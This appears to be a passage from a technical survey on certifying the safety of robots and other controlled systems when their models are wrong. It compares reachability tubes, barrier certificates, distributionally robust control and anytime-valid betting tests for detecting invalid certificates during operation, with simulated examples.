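Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* that no method can do without such a constant when a plan goes beyond the data. They consider a robot about to carry out a fixed sequence of commands. The engineer has a nominal model and a few isolated measurements of single steps on the real robot.

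Suppose a plant fits every measurement exactly, and the plan passes through a state and command with no measurement nearby. Adding a smooth bump of height a, which is zero outside this gap in the data, to the plant's residual gives one new plant, and subtracting the same bump from the original residual gives another. Both new plants still fit every measurement exactly. Under the plan, their states are identical until they reach the gap, and one step later they are 2a apart.

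A deterministic method receives the same input for both plants, so it returns the same tube. If the tube contains both states, its half-width is at least a. The height a can be arbitrarily large, so no finite tube is wide enough for all such pairs. This is the first theorem: a method whose tube is guaranteed to contain the state of every plant consistent with the data must either decline to certify the plan or return an infinitely wide tube.

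Huang and colleagues call the result a trilemma. A method can contain the path of every plant it allows for, keep its tube finite, or leave the residual unrestricted away from the data, but it can't do all three. A proof with independent noise implicitly restricts the residual away from the data, because it assumes that errors at unvisited states have the distribution measured at visited ones.

The construction also works when a feedback controller computes the commands. The controller would measure the same states in both plants until the states reached the gap, so it would issue the same command there, and the next states would again be 2a apart.

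The second theorem covers residuals with known limits on their size, slope and curvature. These limits cap the height of the bump. The slope limit makes the cap proportional to the width of the gap, and the curvature limit makes it proportional to the width squared, so measurements near the plan's path reduce the possible error. The plant's own dynamics then magnify or shrink the difference during the remaining steps. At the end of the plan, the tube must extend to either side by at least

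aG − Ca²,

where G is the magnification of a small difference and C accounts for the curvature of the dynamics. In a simulated car, this lower limit was positive for all 64 combinations of step and state variable that the researchers could test, but the largest was only 0.039 meters. The theorem therefore proves that some width is unavoidable, although in this case the amount it proves is small.

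### Certifying plans for a simulated car

Huang and colleagues' certification method, ForeReach, requires a separate Lipschitz constant for each pair of residual component and input variable. It first compares every pair of measurements and stops if two residuals differ by more than the constants and the measurement error allow, because the constants are then wrong. Otherwise it builds the envelope and propagates a tube made of zonotopes, symmetric shapes that can represent correlations between variables better than boxes can. It issues a certificate only if the tube stays inside a region where the constants apply and never touches an obstacle.

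ForeReach certifies fixed command sequences. It is meant for the learned robot policies that output short blocks of commands and carry them out without correction. Feedback controllers like those in the earlier sections, which react at every step, would need a different calculation.

The main test used a car model with six state variables and 12-step plans lasting 1.2 seconds. The nominal model left out the saturation of the tires' sideways force, which matters in hard turns. The measurements included hard turns in only one direction. "Supported" plans turned hard in that direction, and "unsupported" plans turned hard in the other. The researchers repeated the test with ten random seeds and 250 plans of each type per seed.

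In the table below, coverage is the share of finished tubes that contained the car's true path on unsupported plans. The last two columns give the share of truly safe supported plans that received a certificate.

| Method | Coverage, 25 samples | Coverage, 400 samples | Safe plans certified, 25 samples | Safe plans certified, 400 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForeReach | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 | 0.983 |
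| One calibrated error bound for all states | 0.422 | 0.045 | 0.066 | 0.980 |
| A calibrated bound for each region | 0.422 | 0.902 | 0.066 | 0.070 |
| Fitted Gaussian noise | 0.146 | 0.174 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian process, 2 standard deviations | 0.065 | 0.015 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian process, 3 standard deviations | 0.216 | 0.102 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Earlier Lipschitz method | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

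Fitted Gaussian noise gave excellent results for plans where the data were relevant, but missed the true path in more than 80 percent of the others. More data didn't solve this. With the single calibrated bound, coverage dropped from 0.422 to 0.045 as the number of samples rose, because the new samples all came from the familiar turns and narrowed the tube everywhere, even though they gave no information about turns in the other direction.

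A tube that misses the true path can lead to an accident, though it doesn't always. In a simpler test with a point mass, the single calibrated bound certified every unsupported plan but contained none of the true paths, and half of the certified plans hit the obstacle.

ForeReach's coverage of 1.000 applies only to the tubes it finished. With 400 samples, 94.7 percent of the unsupported plans left the region where the constants applied before the tube was complete. The other 5.3 percent, about 130 plans, produced full tubes that were too wide to rule out a collision, so the method certified no unsupported plans.

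The comparison also favors ForeReach because the researchers computed its Lipschitz constants from the known formula for the simulated model error, while the Gaussian and calibration methods had only the measurements. The researchers also checked that the constants were large enough over the whole region. With valid constants, the theorem guarantees full coverage, so the figure of 1.000 confirms that the calculation works as intended. It doesn't show that an engineer could find such constants for a real car.

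### What the guarantee costs

With 25 samples, ForeReach refused about half of the supported plans that were safe. The location of the samples matters as much as their number. In another test, where a learned policy produced blocks of 20 commands, ForeReach certified 69.5 percent of the safe blocks with 400 samples spread over a fixed grid and 97.1 percent with 400 samples placed along the policy's usual paths. The refusal rate rose from 5 percent in the quarter of blocks closest to the data to 96 percent in the farthest quarter.

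The method also needs a good nominal model, since the envelope has to cover the model's errors. When Huang and colleagues degraded the nominal models, the share of safe supported plans with a certificate fell below half at a degradation of 17 percent for the point mass, but at only 1.4 percent for the car. Replacing the separate constants with a single number for the whole residual left the car without any certificates.

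Engineers who don't know the exact formula for the model error may still know the ranges of its parameters. They can then compute constants that are valid for every combination of values in those ranges. In a simulation with parameter ranges of plus or minus 5 percent, the constants were 1.2 times as large as necessary, and 99 percent of the safe supported plans received a certificate. With ranges of plus or minus 20 percent, the constants were 2.8 times as large as necessary, and 87 percent of those plans received one. The method works only if the formula has the right form and the true parameter values lie within the ranges.

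### A wrong constant that passes the check

Comparing pairs of measurements can disprove a Lipschitz constant but cannot confirm one. In the gain-error example, the comparison would reject L = 0.05, because any two exact measurements differ by 0.07 times the distance between the points where they were taken. But if the residual were zero up to 0.3 and rose steeply beyond it, measurements below 0.3 would be consistent with any L, however small. Huang and colleagues prove that for any finite set of measurements and any constant, some residual fits all the data but violates the constant between measured points.

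The researchers tested the consequences with a model error that was flat at low speeds and rose above a certain speed. All the measurements came from low speeds, and three standard ways of estimating the constant from measured slopes gave 0.000. The researchers then ran ForeReach with a declared constant about 32 times too small. The constant passed the check, but the tube was too narrow, and the method certified a plan that hit the obstacle.

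With bounded measurement noise added, the same constant passed the check again, but the noise widened the tube enough that the method refused the plan at step 7. That refusal was luck, because the noise was unrelated to the error in the constant. The check rejected the constant only after it was halved, which made it even more wrong, and then in just 9 of 140 cases.

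## Proofs that combine bounded model error with random noise

A drone's mass is a fixed number that the engineer may know only roughly, while the wind that pushes the drone changes from moment to moment. The envelope methods of the previous section would need a hard limit on the wind, and a pure noise model would redraw the mass along with the wind. Instead of choosing between them, an engineer can split the residual into two parts:

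x(k+1) = f(x(k)) + r(k) + w(k).

The model error r(k) lies in a known set that may depend on the state, and w(k) is independent noise. The proof takes the worst case over r and the average over w.

### The repaired drift condition

For every safe state x and every error r allowed there, the barrier function must satisfy

E[B(f(x) + r + w)] ≤ B(x) + β,

where the average is over w only. The derivation in the first section then works for the plant itself. Whatever value r has at a given step, B rises by at most β on average, so the plant becomes unsafe within N steps with probability at most η + βN. The error may be biased, constant or dependent on the past, because the argument never averages over it.

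The condition assumes that r is fixed before w is drawn, which is true of any function of the state. If the model error also depends on the disturbance, as when a gust changes a drone's drag, the worst case over r has to be taken inside the average over w. *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan, 2025) studies this stronger form, in which an adversary sees the random input and then picks the next state from a set. In one example, a water tank receives random rainfall each month, and the monthly demand lies between a and b. To bound the probability that the tank runs dry, the paper keeps the rainfall random and sets the demand to b every month. To bound the probability of an overflow, it sets the demand to a.

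An engineer who already has a barrier function B can bound how much adding r weakens the certificate. If B has Lipschitz constant L and r is at most ρ in size, the error raises B by at most Lρ at each step, for any value of the noise. The slack therefore grows from β to at most β + Lρ, and the certified safety probability falls by at most NLρ over N steps. In the numerical example from the first section, B(x) = x² has a slope of at most 2 in the safe region, and the engineer can cap B at 1 outside it, so L = 2. With ρ = 0.001 and N = 100, the certified probability falls by 0.2, from 95 to 75 percent.

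Checking the condition directly gives a much better result. The worst error has the same sign as x, and

(0.95|x| + 0.001)² + 0.0001 ≤ x² + 0.00011

to the accuracy shown. The certificate is then 94.9 percent. The Lipschitz calculation charges for the steepest part of B at every step and ignores the loop's 5 percent contraction, which absorbs most of the error.

Sometimes the bound on r holds only with probability 1 − α. If that probability covers the whole run, the guaranteed probability of safety drops by α only once, however many steps the run has. Wei, Ornik and Tsukamoto (2025) get such a bound in *Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* by using conformal prediction with scores computed over whole runs.

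### Errors in both directions

In the gain-error example, suppose the engineer knows only that the magnitude of the gain error is at most 0.07. The allowed plants include 1.02x, which always fails at step 82 when started from 0.2. No proof that covers every allowed plant can give a positive probability of safety over 100 steps, so the engineer rightly gets no certificate.

Now suppose the true gain error is 0.03 and the engineer has proved this bound. The next state is then at most 0.98|x| in size. Let B be 0 where |x| is at most 0.2 and 1 elsewhere. A run that starts in the inner region never leaves it, so η and β are both 0, and the plant is certain to stay safe over any horizon.

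The noise treatment uses residuals spread evenly between −0.03 and 0.03, with variance 0.0003. With B(x) = x², the certificate over 100 steps is 1 − (0.04 + 0.03) = 0.93, and it reaches zero after 3,200 steps. Part of the difference from the repaired proof comes from the choice of B, since x² would give 0.96 there. But no B can guarantee safety in the noise model, because its Gaussian noise is unbounded.

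| True gain error and its bound | Plant started from 0.2 | Noise treatment, 100 steps | Repaired proof, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | never fails | 93 percent | 100 percent |
| 0.05 | never fails | 88 percent | 100 percent |
| 0.07 | always fails, at step 82 | 80 percent | no certificate |

The noise treatment is too pessimistic about the first two plants and much too optimistic about the third.

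The same calculation can include real noise. With a noise standard deviation of 0.01 and a gain error of at most 0.05, the largest expected value of the next x² is x² + 0.0001. The slack of 0.0001 is the same as without a gain error, so the original 95 percent certificate holds for every plant within the gain error bound.

### Model error and noise in predictive control

A predictive controller repeatedly plans a few seconds ahead with a model and carries out the first action of each plan. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) uses such plans in a filter that checks the actions a learning algorithm proposes. If a plan exists that starts with the proposed action and ends in a known safe set, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it changes the action as little as possible.

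The proof follows the deviation e between the plant and the plan, as in Calafiore's linear case, but with a bounded model error r added:

e(k+1) = 0.95e(k) + r(k) + w(k).

Because this equation is linear, e is the sum of a part driven by r and a part driven by w. Wabersich and colleagues compute a set that the first part cannot leave while r stays within its bound, and another that contains the second part at any given step with probability p_s. If the bound on r is right with probability p_θ, the sum of the two sets contains e at each step with probability at least p_θ × p_s. The probabilities multiply because the noise is independent of the plant's unknown parameters.

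With |r| at most 0.03, the first set extends to 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 on either side of zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 adds about 0.08 at the 99 percent level, so the plan must stay within 0.32 of zero, which allows a start at 0.2. With |r| at most 0.07, the first set alone extends to 1.4, so no plan is acceptable.

The bound on r comes from a linear model fitted to 30 seconds of driving data by Bayesian regression. The regression gives a set of coefficients that contains the true ones with probability p_θ. The bound is the largest difference between the predictions of the models in this set and those of the average model, over a region somewhat larger than the safe one. Unbounded noise can carry the plant out of any region, so the proof also requires the assumption that the bound holds beyond the region where it was computed.

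The filter's test used a simulated car learning to follow a winding path on a road that extends 1 meter to either side of the center line. The filter's margins required the plan to stay within 0.87 meters of the center line. In the first 30 learning episodes, the car left the road many times without the filter and never with it. Over 100 experiments, the filter made learning slightly slower and the final performance slightly worse.

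These safe episodes are better evidence for the design than for its stated probability. The regression assumes a linear plant with unknown coefficients, but the simulated car is nonlinear, and more data would not remove the resulting error.

The 98 percent level in this test also applies to each step separately. Suppose the error bound and the noise each account for about half of the 2 percent chance of failure. Over a 60-step episode, the error bound still contributes 1 percent, but the noise contributes up to 60 percent, so the proof guarantees only a 39 percent chance that every step is safe.

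### From parameter ranges to probability intervals

*Probabilities Are Not Enough* applies the split to plants whose equations are linear once their parameters are fixed. The parameters can take any value in a known convex set, such as the range from 0.75 to 1.25 kilograms for a drone's mass. The noise must be independent and identically distributed, but the engineer needs only samples of it.

The algorithm divides the safe set into regions and considers actions that steer the nominal model to a chosen target. For each noise sample, it computes a set containing every next state that the allowed parameters could produce. The share of samples whose set lies entirely inside a region gives a lower bound on the probability of landing there, and the share whose set intersects the region gives an upper bound. Both bounds include a correction for the limited number of samples. With 20,000 samples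 and a one in 100 million chance of error, the correction adds 0.021 to the upper bound.

Suppose the region runs from 0.5 to 0.6 and the nominal next state is 0.52. If the noise has standard deviation 0.01 and the parameters are exact, the next state lands in the region with probability 0.98. If parameter error can shift the next state by up to 0.03 in either direction, that probability can be anywhere from 0.16 to almost 1.

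The result is an interval Markov decision process, a finite model in which each transition probability is known only to lie in an interval. A standard algorithm finds the policy with the best worst-case chance of success. If each interval is wrong with probability at most 2γ, and there are L regions and M actions, the computed chance of success is a valid lower bound for every allowed parameter value with confidence at least 1 − 2γLM. This confidence level reflects only the randomness of the noise samples, since the proof assumes the worst case for the parameters.

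In the drone test, the controller had to reach a position within 12 steps without exceeding a speed limit. The researchers set the noise almost to zero to isolate the effect of the mass. A comparison method assumed the nominal mass of 1 kilogram. When the true mass was at either end of its range, that method's controllers fell short of the guaranteed probability for 6 percent of the starting states. Controllers that accounted for the mass range never fell short, even for masses well outside it. Because the comparison method ignored the mass error instead of treating it as noise redrawn at each step, the test doesn't measure the harm done by the usual noise treatment.

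The same method can handle some hidden variables. In a five-room building, each room's temperature depends on the neighboring rooms, but a model of all five rooms has ten variables and is too large to divide into regions. The researchers modeled each room separately and treated its neighbors' influence as a bounded error. All rooms were supposed to stay between 18.5 and 23.5 °C, so two rooms could differ by at most 5 degrees. This bound holds as long as the neighbors stay in their range.

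The computation for one room took up to 8 minutes with an uncertain radiator output and 5 minutes without it. Without the separation into rooms, the computation ran out of memory even for a two-room model.

### Barrier functions with a learned error bound

If no formula with a few unknown parameters is available, a Gaussian process can provide the error bound. *Data-Driven Permissible Safe Control with Barrier Certificates* (Mazouz, Skovbekk and colleagues, 2024) builds barrier functions on such bounds. It assumes that the noise distribution is known and that the unknown dynamics have a kernel norm below a known limit. The true function then lies within a computable distance of the learned one with probability at least 1 − δ. The earlier study of neural networks, also led by Mazouz, had no separate term for learning error in its proof.

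They divide the safe set into cells and give the barrier function a constant value bᵢ in each. The drift condition for cell i becomes

Σ bⱼpᵢⱼ + pᵢᵤ ≤ bᵢ + β,

where pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from cell i to cell j, and pᵢᵤ is the probability of leaving the safe set. The noise and the learning error together give an interval for each probability, and the condition must hold for all values in these intervals. A linear program finds the bᵢ that minimize η + βN.

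The aim is to find every action the controller can safely take, so that a learning algorithm has as much freedom as possible. The search starts by allowing all actions in all cells. While the certificate is below the target, it removes the combination of cell and action range that needs the largest slack, then computes a new barrier function. If some cell has no actions left, the search reports failure.

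The target in the tests was a 99.99 percent probability of staying safe for 100 steps. For a linear system with known dynamics, the algorithm kept 93.6 percent of the possible actions. It kept 88.8 percent when the dynamics were learned from 500 measurements and 91.2 percent with 2,000. For a simplified car, the share rose from 39.5 percent with 500 measurements to 49.5 percent with 1,500. In 1,000 simulated runs of each system with randomly chosen permitted actions, the state never left the safe set. At 95 percent confidence, this rules out failure rates above 0.3 percent, which is 30 times the rate the certificate allows.

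Mazouz and colleagues learned both test systems with a squared exponential kernel and a prior mean of zero, but both systems contain a term proportional to x. The theorem's assumption therefore fails for both, as it did for the residual 0.07x in the previous section, though the error bounds may still have held.

The method also combines the learning error and the noise into a single probability for each step, although the learning error is fixed. This only makes the certified probability of safety slightly lower than necessary if the error bound is valid, but the certificate doesn't apply to any run if the bound is invalid.

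### Families of noise distributions

Another approach keeps the model error inside the noise term but replaces the single distribution with a family of distributions, called an ambiguity set, and requires the proof to hold for the worst member. Many recent papers use a Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution within a given distance θ of a nominal one. In the version used here, the distance between two distributions is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability mass must move to turn one into the other.

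*Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as a game. At each step the controller picks an action, and an adversary who knows the state and the action picks a distribution from the ball. The paper's barrier functions must satisfy the drift condition for every distribution in the ball.

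A deterministic model error r(x) corresponds to the adversary strategy that puts all the probability on r(x) at each state x. The ball therefore covers the error if each of these one-point distributions lies within θ of the nominal distribution. *A dynamic game approach to distributionally robust safety specifications for stochastic systems* (2017) lets the adversary use the whole history, so its strategies also include errors that depend on past states, such as the pull of a swinging load.

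For a nominal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, the distance to a single value r is √(r² + s²). In the gain-error example, s is 0.040 and the largest residual is 0.07, so the radius θ must be at least 0.081. With this radius, the certificate based on B(x) = x² reaches zero within 14 steps, so it correctly gives no guarantee for 100 steps.

Engineers often choose a much smaller radius. *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) centers the ball on N independent samples and sets its radius θ so that the ball contains the distribution that generated them with a chosen confidence. With 10,000 residuals from the gain-error plant, a radius of 0.001 gives about 96 percent confidence. The certified probability of staying safe for 100 steps from a starting state of 0.2 is then 79 percent, although every such run fails. More data would shrink the radius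 further. The ball accounts for sampling error in the residual histogram, but the plant doesn't draw its residual at any one state from that histogram.

### Why independent distributions are not enough

Chen and colleagues note that in some applications the disturbance has one unknown distribution that never changes. A game in which the adversary must keep to one distribution would describe these applications better, but it is too hard to compute. They therefore let the adversary choose the distribution again at each step, which is essential for representing model error.

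Suppose the controller overshoots, so that the nominal model is −0.95x and the plant is −1.02x. The residual is −0.07x, and the plant again fails at step 82 when started from 0.2. Let the ambiguity set contain every distribution supported on [−0.07, 0.07], but require each run to draw all its disturbances independently from one of them. For every distribution in the set, the failure probability over 100 steps is below 4 percent. A constant push of 0.07 has little effect because the loop reverses the effect of earlier pushes at every step, and random pushes partly cancel. The plant fails because its residual changes sign with the state at every step, and independent draws from a fixed distribution are unlikely to follow that pattern for long.

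Distributions that vary over time in a way fixed in advance could reproduce the residuals of one noise-free run, because those residuals form a fixed sequence. With real noise, the state differs from run to run, and a residual that depends on the state differs with it, so these distributions could not reproduce it.

Assuming independence also limits what a designer gains from an ambiguity set. *Distributionally robust LMI synthesis for LTI systems* (2025) reports an earlier finding that state-feedback controllers adapt to correlated disturbances from Wasserstein sets but not to uncorrelated ones. A designer who allows only uncorrelated disturbances may therefore get the same controller as without the ambiguity set.

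### Balls around whole runs

Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, put the ball around the distribution of the whole noise sequence, so the disturbances in a run can depend on one another. Their distance is stricter than the root-mean-square version because it requires a way to pair every sequence from the true distribution with a nominal sequence at most θ away.

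Let H be the smallest safety margin during a run, and suppose that H changes by at most L times the change in the noise sequence. Paired runs then have margins that differ by at most Lθ, so

P(H < 0) under any distribution in the ball ≤ P(H ≤ Lθ) under the nominal one.

The engineer can simulate the nominal model and count every run with a margin of Lθ or less as a failure.

In the gain-error example without noise, the nominal run from 0.2 has a margin of 0.8, and L is 20 if the size of a sequence is measured by its largest entry. With a gain error of at most 0.03, Lθ is 0.6, which is below the margin, so the run passes. It fails with a bound of 0.07, because Lθ is then 1.4. The repaired drift condition gives the same results.

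Cherenson and colleagues use this test to decide how long a fast controller may drive before a cautious backup takes over. For a simulated racing car, they took one-step residuals from recorded laps. The simulated disturbances depended on the last five control inputs, but the nominal distribution used only the current input. With θ set to 0.25, the car safely completed 92 percent of 50 half laps, versus 76 percent without the filter, and its average speed fell from 52.5 to 51.6 meters per second.

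The theorem assumes that the radius θ is known, and the paper suggests tuning it when it is unknown. A tuned radius may be too small to contain the true distribution. The guarantee also applies to each decision separately, not to a whole half lap, which contains about 900 decisions. The evidence for the racing car's safety therefore comes from the 50 trials, in which the filter prevented about eight failures.

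### Balls around the state

*L1-DRAC* (2025) points out that most distributionally robust control assumes that the dynamics are accurate and only the disturbance distribution is uncertain. If the errors in the dynamics depend on the state, the perturbations become correlated and have unknown distributions, even when the underlying noise is ordinary Brownian motion. The paper proves that, under its adaptive controller, the distribution of the state itself stays within a Wasserstein ball.

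*Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) places this adaptive controller beneath a policy that learns from expert demonstrations. The policy sets the intended path, and the controller limits the deviation caused by model error and noise. The ball's radius comes from the controller's design, so it doesn't shrink when the engineer collects more residuals. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Adaptive Covariance Steering* (2025) uses such balls for planning, also without samples from the true distribution.

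A ball around the state's distribution at each moment does not directly certify a whole run. Suppose the distribution stays within a root-mean-square distance of 0.1 from a fixed path, and the path stays at least 0.8 from danger. At any one moment, the state is unsafe with probability at most 0.1²/0.8², or 1.6 percent. Summing this bound over 100 moments gives more than 100 percent, so certifying the whole run requires a bound on the joint distribution of the states or a drift condition that links one step to the next.

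## Testing a safety certificate during operation

The bounds in the last two sections depend on constants that no finite log can confirm, but each step of operation gives the engineer some evidence about the proof. The drift condition limits how fast the barrier function B may rise on average, and the engineer can compute B from each measured state. The engineer can therefore test the condition without knowing whether the residuals are Gaussian, independent or unbiased.

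### Betting against the certificate

A single rise in B is weak evidence that the drift condition fails, because random noise can raise B even when the condition holds. Cao and colleagues therefore accumulate evidence over a whole run by placing bets. They try to disprove the null hypothesis that the expected next value of B, given everything observed so far, never exceeds the present value. This hypothesis is the drift condition without slack.

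The test starts with one unit of play money. Before each step, a program sets a stake λ from past observations only. After the step, it multiplies the money by the betting factor

1 + λ(B(k+1) − B(k)).

The money grows when B rises and shrinks when B falls. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected factor is at most 1 for any stake, so no betting rule can make the money grow on average. The money can't become negative if λ is at most 1/B(k), because B can't fall below 0.

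Ville's inequality, which also gave the quadruped's safety bound, then implies that the running product of the factors has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. An alarm set to go off when the product reaches 20 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 5 percent, however often the engineer checks the product and whenever the run ends. An ordinary significance test is designed for a fixed amount of data, so repeating it after every step would produce more and more false alarms.

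### Six steps of warning, or none

The largest admissible stake, λ = 1/B(k), turns the betting factor into B(k+1)/B(k). The product over T steps is then simply B(T)/B(0).

In the gain-error example, B(x) = x² grows by a factor of 1.0404 at every step. When the plant starts from 0.2, the product passes 20 and raises the alarm at step 76, when x is 0.90. The plant fails six steps later, at step 82.

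With this stake, the test raises an alarm when B reaches 20 times its starting value. Since B is at least 1 in every unsafe state, the alarm comes no later than the failure if B(0) is at most 0.05. If the plant starts at 0.25, B(0) is 0.0625 and the alarm comes only when B reaches 1.25, so the plant fails first.

The certificate for the gain-error example also has slack, which the calculation above ignored. Giacobbe and colleagues, who developed a similar betting test, subtract the allowed drift from each observed change before betting on it. The largest admissible stake becomes 1/(B(k) + β), and the betting factor becomes

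B(k+1)/(B(k) + β).

The table gives the result for the two values of β from the earlier sections. The larger value came from data covering the whole safe region.

| Slack β | Product at step 82, when the plant fails | Step at which the product passes 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.7 | 76 |
| 0.0001 | 24.2 | 78 |
| 0.00163 | 9.5 | 102, if the run could continue |

With a slack of 0.00163, the plant fails before the alarm goes off. A different betting rule wouldn't help, because every rise in B after the first step exceeds the slack, which makes the largest stake the best one.

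The slack allows B to rise by 0.163 over 100 steps, about four times its starting value of 0.04. Early in the run, B rises by only about as much as the slack allows, so these steps provide almost no evidence against the certificate. By the time the rises are clearly too large, the plant is close to the edge. Treating the gain error as noise made the certificate false, and it also delays the evidence against the certificate because it creates all of the slack.

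The engineer can get an earlier warning by bounding how far B could fall in one step. The stakes above allow for a fall to 0. Giacobbe and colleagues use a tighter bound for their robot on a slope, which moves only 0.01 per step. Suppose the engineer of the gain-error plant knows from its physical limits that the residual never exceeds 0.1 in size. The model predicts 0.95x, so from x = 0.5 the next state can't be below 0.375. This more than doubles the largest admissible stake there, and even with the slack of 0.00163 the alarm comes at step 62, 20 steps before the failure.

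### Results for valid and invalid certificates

Cao and colleagues compared the largest stake with an adaptive one, which depends on recent changes in B. The adaptive rule reduces the weight of each past change by 8 percent per step and sets the stake to zero when the weighted sum of changes is negative. Without this reduction, the sum would equal B(k) − B(0), so an early fall in B could offset a later rise.

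They simulated 1,000 runs of up to 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states. They had proved the certificates for two systems valid. In a third test, they added a disturbance to the second system from step 100 onward, which made its certificate invalid. They had found a counterexample to the last system's neural-network certificate.

| System | Certificate | Starts with more than 5 percent alarms, largest stake | Starts with more than 5 percent alarms, adaptive stake |
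|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional polynomial | valid | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Van der Pol oscillator | valid | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Van der Pol oscillator with added disturbance | invalid | 18.1 percent | 82.1 percent |
| Polynomial oscillator with neural controller | invalid | 24.0 percent | 79.0 percent |

The theorem guarantees these zeros for the valid certificates, apart from sampling error, so the results for the invalid ones are more informative. The largest stake worked well only from starting states with a small B, as we would expect from the calculation for the gain-error example.

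An alarm can go off even when the machine isn't in danger. With a threshold that starts higher and falls to 20 by the last step, 47 percent of the runs with the added disturbance raised an alarm. Their certificate was wrong, but none of them became unsafe.

The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence of safety, since the theorem limits only false alarms. For the neural controller, 43 percent of runs became unsafe without intervention. Stopping each run at the alarm reduced this to 23 percent. The evidence typically took about 300 steps to reach the threshold, which was too slow to prevent the remaining failures.

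### Why detection can take thousands of steps

In the gain-error example, B rises by 4 percent at every step. Real noise makes a rise of this size much harder to detect. Suppose the relative change in B averages 4 percent but has a standard deviation of 100 percent. A large stake would lose too much when B falls, and even the best constant stake makes the money grow by only about 0.04²/2, or 0.08 percent, per step. The money would take about 3,700 steps to reach 20, instead of 76.

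Measured delays are of this order. Giacobbe and colleagues simulated a linear system whose control input was weaker than its certificate assumed, which is another kind of gain error. With an input 20 percent too weak, all 50 runs raised an alarm, and the median delay ranged from 1,349 to 2,264 steps, depending on the betting rule. With an input 5 percent too weak, the drift condition failed at every step, but no betting rule detected the failure in more than 19 of the 50 runs.

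Giacobbe and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the delay. If the average score (the excess change in B divided by the largest possible loss) is at least ε and no score exceeds 1, the test raises an alarm with probability at least 1 − γ within

(8/ε²) log(1/(δργ))

steps. Here δ is the false-alarm level and ρ is the money held by a suitable betting rule when the violation begins. Halving the violation quadruples this limit. For the input that was 20 percent too weak, ε was about 0.038, and with ρ = 1 the formula gives about 20,000 steps for an even chance of an alarm. The measured delays were roughly a tenth of that.

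Some certificates fail only in part of the state space. In a simulated building with 8 percent more heat loss than modeled, the drift condition failed at about a quarter of the steps. Rules that weighted all past scores equally or favored recent ones raised no alarms in 50 runs. A rule that favored scores from nearby states raised an alarm in every run, after a median of 3,043 steps. With 12 percent more heat loss, the median fell to 732 steps.

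### Stopping a robot arm

The simplest response to an alarm is to hand control to a fallback. Cao and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot arm controlled by a pretrained policy that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack while staying inside a box-shaped workspace. When the alarm went off, the fallback set the motion command to zero and locked the joints.

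The researchers learned one barrier function per task from 20 fault-free runs. They then introduced six faults, including commands rotated by 90 to 180 degrees and a constant push on the hand. To get earlier alarms, they used a threshold that started at about 4 and rose to 10 after 300 steps. This raised the guaranteed limit on the chance of a false alarm in each run from 10 to 27 percent.

The arm left the workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without the stop and in 19 with it. When an alarm preceded an exit, it came a median of 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds, earlier. In most of the remaining failures, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, too soon for the test to catch. A constant threshold of 10 would have allowed 40 unsafe runs.

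There were no alarms in the 30 fault-free runs, which at 95 percent confidence rules out false-alarm rates above about 10 percent. The experiment didn't test a simpler rule that stops the arm near the edge of the workspace, which might also have caught some of the fast exits, so the results don't show how much the betting test adds.

Locking the joints is a suitable fallback for an arm, but a drone can't stop in mid-air this way. A fallback needs its own safety argument, which must hold in whatever state the machine is in when the alarm goes off and must not rely on the model that has just failed. In the gain-error example, a fallback that takes more than six steps to act would be too late even without slack.

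The stop also doesn't complete the task, and only 10 of the 180 faulty runs succeeded with it, compared with 12 without it. Cao and colleagues therefore used three more runs for each task and fault to fit a model of how the faulty arm responded to commands, and used that model to correct the commands. The corrected policy left the workspace in one of 180 runs and completed the task in 101.

Each new episode or corrected controller needs a new test, and the error probabilities add up. After 20 tests at the 5 percent level, the upper bound on the total error probability reaches 100 percent. Cao and colleagues suggest halving the level with each episode, which keeps the total below a chosen limit but makes later violations harder to detect. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) addresses the same problem for controllers that must pass a test before each update, and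 reuses the error allowance from a successful test in the next one.

### Starting with the cautious margin

An engineer can also start with the fallback and relax it as evidence accumulates. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) starts with a safety margin known to cover the model error and tests smaller margins during operation. The null hypothesis for each smaller margin is that the model error exceeds it with probability at least α at every step. With α = 0.1 and a stake of 0.5, the evidence against this hypothesis is multiplied by 1.05 at each step where the error stays within the margin and by 0.55 at each step where it doesn't. A margin can pass at the 5 percent level after the error stays within it for 62 steps in a row.

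Passing the test proves only that the risk was below α at some earlier time. The state, command and disturbance have changed since then, so the controller can use the smaller margin now only with a known bound on how much the risk has grown. Without that bound, it returns to the large margin.

In simulations of a robot in a maze, the risk limit was 30 percent per step. One version of the method cut the average margin to 52 percent of the cautious margin and shortened the trip from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds, without ever exceeding the limit. Adjusting the margin with an adaptive conformal method gave almost the same trip time but exceeded the limit at some point in 65.5 percent of runs.

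The limit applies to violations of the barrier condition at single steps, which need not cause a collision. The proof guarantees little over a whole run, because at the 80 percent confidence used in this test, the theorem's upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe set reaches 100 percent within five steps of the earliest possible switch to a smaller margin.

### Correcting the safety value

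A system can also use observed prediction errors to adjust its controller before any test has rejected the safety certificate. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) does this for robots that rely on a world model, a neural network that predicts a compressed description of the next camera image. A second network gives each description a safety value, and a backup policy takes over when the value is too low. Because the second network learned from the world model's predictions, it inherits their errors.

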